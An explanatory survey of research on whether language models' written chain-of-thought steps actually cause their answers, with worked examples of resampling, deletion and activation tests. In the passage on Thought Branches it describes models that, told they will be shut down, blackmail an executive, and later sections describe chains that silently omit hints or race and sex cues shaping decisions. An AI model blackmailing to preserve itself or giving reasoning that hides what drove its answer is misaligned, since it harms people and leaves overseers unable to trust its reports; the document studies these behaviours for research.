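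The clearest evidence of sensitivity to structure comes from a model that Yiwei Wu, Atticus Geiger and Raphaël Millière trained in 2025 on short computer programs. Each line gave a letter either a number or the value of another letter, as in "a = 5, b = a, c = b", and the model had to find the value of one of them. The letters and numbers changed from program to program, so learning a link between "c" and 5 wouldn't have helped. By intervening on the activations, the researchers found that attention passed the right value along the chain, despite distracting letters and numbers elsewhere in the program. They trained this small model for a single task, so the result doesn't show how often large language models do the same, but it does show that a transformer can learn to follow structure. The model first guessed numbers at random, then relied on a shortcut that favoured the first lines of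 the program, and only later learned to follow the chain. Nina's inference from the rain might turn into an association with enough practice, whereas training replaced much of this model's guesswork with a rule.

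## Do a language model's written reasoning steps bring about its answer?

Many current language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model asked how many days remain until Ann's birthday may write "Her birthday is 12 March. Today is 10 March. 12 − 10 = 2", and then answer "two days". This text looks like a record of how the model got its answer, just as "I was wondering how Ann was" sounds like a record of how the thinker came to think of her birthday. With a model, though, researchers can change the text and see whether the answer changes too.

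### Following, affecting and reporting

A written step may follow logically from what comes before it, affect the answer, or report what affected the answer, and it can do any of these without the others. Suppose the question about Ann comes with a note saying "A professor thinks the answer is three days."

| What the model writes | Does it follow? | Does it affect the answer? | Does it report what did? |
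|---|---|---|---|
| "12 − 10 = 2", when the model would have answered "two" anyway | Yes | No | No |
| "Today should count as well, so that makes 3", which the note led it to write and which leads it to answer "three" | No | Yes | No |
| "The professor says three, so it is three", when the note had already settled the answer | No | No | Yes |

Faithfulness is the degree to which a written chain of thought reflects what determined the model's answer. The term therefore belongs mainly in the last column, but researchers often also use it for the other two.

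*C²-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) uses causal words to describe whether a step follows logically from earlier ones. Mittal and Arike took 450 mathematics solutions in which people had marked every step as correct, and had a language model replace one step in each with a plausible one that didn't follow. Three other models then judged the replaced step. Their instructions said that a step "causally follows" if it is a direct logical consequence of the earlier steps, which contain everything needed to derive it. The judges rejected between 83 and 95 per cent of the replaced steps, but also between 10 and 30 per cent of the original ones. When asked to find the replaced step in a whole solution, they succeeded only 56 to 68 per cent of the time. The study tested how well models recognise a break in the logic, but didn't check whether any of the steps had affected an answer.

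In *CausalFlip*, Wang, Zhu and Li (2026) use "causal" differently, to refer to whether a model is right about causes in the world. In one of their examples, the monsoon season increases both umbrella sales and traffic jams, but the sales do not cause the jams. They paired similarly worded questions that had opposite answers, trained models on one question from each pair and tested them on the other. They also call chain-of-thought reasoning "essentially correlational instead of causal", because a model produces each step according to its probability given the question and the earlier steps.

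This doesn't show that the steps don't affect one another. A man who wrongly believes that falling barometers cause storms may think "The barometer is falling" and then "There will be a storm." He is wrong about the weather, but the first thought may still have caused the second. Similarly, a model may have learned only which words tend to go together, and its written steps may still determine its answer. One of Wang and colleagues' results suggests that they can. When text unrelated to the causes in the question came before the reasoning, models that had learned to write out their steps lost more accuracy than models that had learned to answer without them.

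### Four ways to test a step

Researchers mostly use four tests, and a change in the answer means something different in each.

| Test | What the researchers do | What a changed answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting short | Stop after a step and make the model answer at once | The text so far is not enough to produce the usual answer |
| Altering | Change a number or a phrase in the step | The model uses what the step says |
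| Deleting | Remove the step and keep the others | The other steps don't make up for it |
| Resampling | Remove the step and all that follows, then let the model write on from there many times | The step affects where the reasoning goes |

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) describes a case in which two of these tests give different results. A model had to say how many binary digits it takes to write the base-16 number 66666. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model was on course to answer 5 × 4 = 20. But the first 6 needs only three binary digits (110), so the right answer is 19. In its thirteenth sentence the model proposed converting the number to decimal, which eventually led it to 19. Resampling showed a steep rise in accuracy at that sentence. Making the model answer immediately after it did not reveal the sentence's importance, presumably because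 the model had only announced the conversion and had not yet done it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers keep the thirteenth sentence and let the model continue 100 times, and 80 of the continuations end in 19. They then remove the sentence and let the model continue 100 times from the end of the twelfth, and 50 end in 19. The difference of 30 percentage points understates the effect of the sentence's meaning, because in 40 of the new continuations the model immediately writes another sentence with the same meaning, and 32 of those end in 19. In the other 60 it writes something different, and only 18, or 30 per cent, end in 19. So starting the conversion at this point, instead of doing something else, raises the chance of the right answer from 30 to 80 per cent.

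The comparison is fair because all the continuations begin from the same text, and only the random choice of tokens decides which sentence comes next. With 100 continuations, chance could easily produce a difference of 5 points, but almost certainly not one of 50.

Bogdan and colleagues compare all the answers a model gives, not just the right one. They use a measure called KL divergence:

importance = sum over all answers of p′ × ln(p′ ÷ p)

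Here p is the probability of an answer when the sentence is kept, and p′ is its probability when a different sentence replaces it. If 19 and 20 are the only possible answers, the importance of the thirteenth sentence is 0.3 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.2), or 0.58. If replacing a sentence didn't change the probability of either answer, its importance would be 0.

They applied the method to 20 chains from DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, using one correct and one incorrect chain for each of ten hard mathematics problems. The chains averaged 144 sentences. When the researchers made the model answer immediately, calculations changed its answer most. When they resampled, plans and second thoughts mattered more than calculations. The two results are compatible because a calculation may supply the number that the answer needs, but the model will usually do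 that calculation anyway once it has settled on a plan.

This study compared plans, calculations and other kinds of sentence. It didn't find that correct steps have more effect than incorrect ones, although Mittal and Arike cite it for the claim that correct steps that advance a solution have an outsized causal effect.

Bogdan and colleagues also blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on each later sentence. In the chain about 66666, sentence 12 stated a decision to check the first answer. Blocking attention to it had a marked effect on sentence 43, which stated that there were now two different answers, and on sentence 66, which explained why 20 was wrong. So a written chain of thought need not be an example of chaining, because a sentence can directly affect another one fifty sentences later.

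### Steps that return and steps that repeat

Replacing a sentence doesn't always remove its idea. If the model doesn't start the conversion in sentence 13, it may still do so in sentence 25. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resample again wherever the idea returns, until it no longer appears. In the invented example, 18 of the 60 continuations that began differently still gave the answer 19. If only 6 of 60 do so when the idea never returns, its effect is 70 percentage points rather than 50.

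Macar and colleagues tried this on a scenario in which a model handles a company's email. The model reads that it is about to be shut down and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Some models then threaten to expose him. The researchers collected 20 chains that led to blackmail from each of four models. Some sentences in these chains seem to state a motive, such as "My primary goal is survival." These sentences usually disappeared for good after one to four rounds of resampling, and the models blackmailed about as often without them. Their importance was only 0.001 to 0.003, which would be a shift of two or three percentage points if there were two possible answers and a starting probability of 80 per cent. Sentences that set out a plan had more effect.

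The threat of being shut down may still have played a part in the blackmail. The emails about the shutdown, which remain when the sentence about survival is removed, could have produced both that sentence and the blackmail, just as a background concern with Ann could produce both of the thinker's thoughts. Macar and colleagues don't claim to have settled whether the models were trying to preserve themselves, since they examined only the text.

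Deletion has a similar problem, because a chain may contain the same information more than once. In the chain about 66666, the model worked out that the number is 419,430 in decimal and later confirmed it, so deleting either statement leaves the other. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* that the steps after a deleted one may also contain what it supplied. The model then used 419,430 in a formula, for example, so the number remains there even if the step that produced it is deleted. An unchanged answer therefore shows that the model no longer needs the step, but the step may still have had an effect when the model wrote it.

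Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, try to allow for steps that repeat one another by testing each step twice. They slightly change the numbers in a step and measure how much this alters the model's confidence in its original answer, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. The step's score is the average of the two effects. Suppose changing a step lowers the model's confidence from 0.98 to 0.97 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.60 to 0.10 when they are changed. The score is then (0.01 + 0.50) ÷ 2, or 0.255. Simply deleting the step would have made it look useless, although it can produce the answer when the others fail.

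Even so, many steps scored close to zero. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it has minimal effect, and report the share of steps that score 0.005 or less. A revision of the paper covers newer models. On a standard set of mathematics problems, the share was nearly 60 per cent for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35 per cent for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 per cent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Some decorative steps were checks. In one example, the researchers altered the numbers in the earlier steps but left a correct check in place, and the model still gave a wrong answer.

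These shares probably overstate how many steps have no effect at all on the answer. The researchers measured the model's confidence by making it answer straight after the step, so a plan that matters only because it leads to a later calculation can get a low score. The decision to convert 66666 to decimal would have scored low for this reason. But the scores do reflect real differences between steps. When the researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron's chains, its accuracy hardly fell, but it fell quickly when they removed the highest-scoring ones.

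Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, looked for the smallest set of reasoning steps that would still produce the right answer, using five models and two sets of mathematics problems. They cut each chain of steps at the earliest point where it was enough to produce the right answer. They then removed steps one at a time, as long as the model still answered correctly and the remaining text was still something the model could plausibly have written. On average, 18 to 31 per cent of the steps were left.

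They had chosen which steps to remove first by measuring how strongly each step influenced later ones inside the model. But removing steps in a random order worked nearly as well, leaving 22 to 33 per cent, and for one model on one set of problems it worked better. If almost any order of removal leaves a set of about the same size, several different sets of steps would probably be enough, so there may be no single set that a chain needs.

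### Why editing and resampling disagree

Macar and colleagues also tried to stop models from blackmailing by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, raised an ethical worry or suggested a pause. They wrote some of these sentences themselves and took others from different models or from the same model's reasoning in another run. The inserted sentences had little effect. The researchers then let the model continue from the same point many times and selected continuations in which it wrote such a sentence itself. These sentences had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

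One reason is that a model often ignores a sentence that doesn't fit. In one chain, after the inserted words "Actually, I'm not sure about this", the model continued discussing who held the keycard to the server room. In the blackmail scenario, about a quarter of the handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the text that followed, compared with 11 per cent of the model's own sentences.

The difference between the effects of the model's own sentences and the handwritten ones must come from the words and how they fit the preceding text. A model's stored activations depend only on the text so far, so pasting in the same words at the same place would have had the same effect, whether or not real doubt lay behind them. The model's own doubt may be about the specific email it is planning to send, while a handwritten sentence has to suit any plan. An edited step may therefore be a poor substitute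 for what the model would have written, which can make written reasoning seem less important than it is.

*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) argues that editing can also make written steps seem more important than they are. The prompts listed facts about things with made-up names, in the form "The r of X is Y". The model had to follow a chain of two to six facts and write down the name it reached at each step. When the researchers changed one of the written names, Qwen3-4B switched to the answer that the new name implied in 88 per cent of cases. They then left the written name alone and replaced the activations at that point, in one layer, with those from a run in which the model had written the other name. This produced the predicted answer in 77 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent when they put the same activations in a random place.

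They conclude that editing overstates how much the answer depends on the written steps, but this assumes that the lower figure is the true one. Replacing activations in one layer leaves the original name in the text, and the layers below can still pass on information about it. When the researchers replaced activations for the underlying fact in the prompt, on which the answer clearly should depend, they got the predicted answer in only 83 per cent of cases. Some of the gap between the two figures may therefore come from the limits of this method. Changing the written word is a more direct test of whether it matters. With both methods, the researchers found that most of the steps in this task affected the answer.

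### After the answer has settled

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut chains of reasoning short after every sentence and recorded what the model would answer at that point and how confident it was. They tested three models on competition mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. Confidence usually rose unevenly. In one model, gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump in confidence was typically more than four times the next largest, and the answer stayed the same afterwards.

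The researchers call this jump the commitment boundary. It came 43 to 68 per cent of the way through the chain in gpt-oss-20b, depending on the task, and often only 13 to 23 per cent of the way through in gemma-4-26B. Before the boundary, the model sometimes held one or more other answers with some confidence and then gave them up, so some changes of mind in the text were real. After it, the model often went on expressing doubts and checking its work, but its answer no longer changed, so Scalena and colleagues describe these later steps as epiphenomenal.

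To test this, they changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning chains. The model kept its answer in 61 per cent of runs when they changed a fifth of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95 per cent when they changed a fifth of those after it. When they changed half the numbers, the figures were 27 and 72 per cent.

The comparison isn't quite even, because when the researchers changed the later numbers, the model could still read the intact reasoning that had led to its answer. When they changed the earlier ones, they also removed the rest of the chain, so the model had no correct version to use. The last figure is also hard to reconcile with the word "epiphenomenal". With half the later numbers wrong, the model changed its answer in 28 per cent of runs, so it must still have been reading those sentences. Normally they make no difference because they agree with the answer it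 already has. Huxley's steam whistle, by contrast, would not move the train whatever note it sounded. The sentences also differ from the idle thought in the exclusion argument, because researchers can change a sentence without changing anything before it.

### When a model needs to write

A model computes each token in a fixed number of layers. If that is enough for the question, the written steps may add nothing. A model can say how many legs a spider has without writing "spider", and it can probably find the number of days between 10 March and 12 March without writing a subtraction. To multiply two ten-digit numbers, it would probably have to write down intermediate results and use them later. Macar and colleagues cite an argument by Scott Emmons and others that when a model can't do the whole computation in one pass, it has to put its goals and conclusions into the text.

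If a model fails a problem without a chain and solves it with one, something in the chain must have helped, but not necessarily most of it. Nikankin and colleagues used only problems that the model got wrong at least four times out of five when answering directly, and could still remove over two-thirds of the steps. Scalena and colleagues also excluded questions that the model could answer correctly without a chain, and still found long stretches of text after the answer had settled.

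The results with made-up names suggest that a harder task doesn't always make a model rely more on its written steps. For Qwen3-4B, replacing the activations at a written step worked about equally well on short and long problems. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, it worked in 68 per cent of cases with two facts to follow but only 30 per cent with six. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane take this to mean that the smaller model's steps become mere narration as problems get harder. But changing the written name still had more effect than replacing the activations at every length, so the smaller model may have been using its steps in a way that a change to one layer doesn't capture.

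### Hints that the chain leaves out

A reasoning step can affect the answer without mentioning what else affected it. To test for such omissions, researchers add something to the question that is likely to sway the answer, then check whether the written reasoning mentions it. Nisbett and Wilson ran a similar test on people, using the word pair "ocean–moon".

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, which had no special training in long reasoning, prompts that nudged them toward a particular answer. In some prompts, the answer to every worked example was (A). In others, the user suggested an answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points, yet the models' explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern or the suggestion and gave other reasons for the answer instead.

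Models trained to reason before answering are more likely to mention what influenced their answers, but they don't do so reliably. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave such models six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. The same year, James Chua and Owain Evans reported a rate of 59 per cent for R1, compared with 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without this training. The rate depends on which hints researchers use and what they count as mentioning one, so neither of R1's figures is a fixed property of the model.

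These rates are also hard to interpret for a single answer. Suppose a model chooses (B) in 18 of 100 attempts without a hint, and in 30 of 100 when told that a professor favours (B). The hint accounts for about 12 of the 30. If one of the 30 chains doesn't mention the professor, the hint may have influenced the answer without being mentioned, or the answer may be one of the 18 or so that would have been (B) anyway. The same problem arose with the students who said "Tide".

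Macar and colleagues studied chains of thought that don't mention a hint given in the prompt. They chose 40 multiple-choice questions on which a professor's supposed opinion made a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model at least 10 percentage points more likely to give a particular wrong answer. For each question, they picked a chain that gave this answer without mentioning the professor. They then removed the hint from the prompt and had the model continue 100 times from the chain's first sentence, 100 times from its first two sentences, and so on. The more of the chain the model was given, the more often it gave the wrong answer, and the increase was usually gradual.

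These continuations didn't include the hint, so only the pasted text could have made the wrong answer more likely. The chains therefore helped to produce the answer and didn't just justify one the model had already chosen, though the model didn't mention in them that the hint had shaped its reasoning. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint affects many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider.

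The experiment is weaker evidence that the hint shaped these particular chains. A chain that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would presumably also have led the model to that answer when pasted in. Comparing chains written with and without hints gives better evidence. The word "Wait", which often introduces a second thought, appeared 30 per cent less often when there was a hint. The researchers decided which prompts contained a hint, so the hint itself must have made the model reconsider less.

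A candidate's name can act in the same way. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview applicants for a job in information technology. The CVs differed only in the name, which suggested a Black or White man or woman. Models almost never mention race or sex as a reason in such tasks, but the names affected which other points came up, such as whether the applicant was overqualified, and these points affected the decision. On average, differences in what the chains mentioned could account for about 78 per cent of the gap in decisions between Black women and White men. This estimate comes from a statistical model, not an intervention, but it suggests that a reader could agree with every sentence in a chain and still miss the bias, because the bias lay in which sentences the model wrote.

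### What a sensible chain is evidence of

If the steps in a chain are true and support the answer, a reader has good reason to accept the answer, whatever produced it. But she has to check the steps herself, and missing steps are easy to overlook. When Mittal and Arike removed 70 per cent of the steps from the middle of correct solutions, their judges still rated the solutions about 3 out of 4 for completeness.

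The reader can tell much less about whether the steps affected the answer. Models learn from text in which people reason sensibly, so they often write sensible steps whether or not they use them. Nikankin and colleagues asked a strong model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to identify the removable steps in reasoning chains. It was right at most 60 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 50. A simple program that used the activations of the model that had written the chain was right at least 80 per cent of the time. If the reader knows that the model can't solve such problems without writing, she can conclude that some of the text mattered, but no more than that.

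She should also be careful about what she infers when a hint is missing from a chain. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the professor's note did or didn't change the model's answer, and the chain contains no mention of the note. If such hints appear in the chain 25 per cent of the time when they have changed the answer, and never otherwise, the probability that the note changed the answer falls only from 50 to 43 per cent. If they appear 59 per cent of the time, it falls to 29 per cent. If she can run the model herself, she will learn more by asking the question many times with the note and many times without it.
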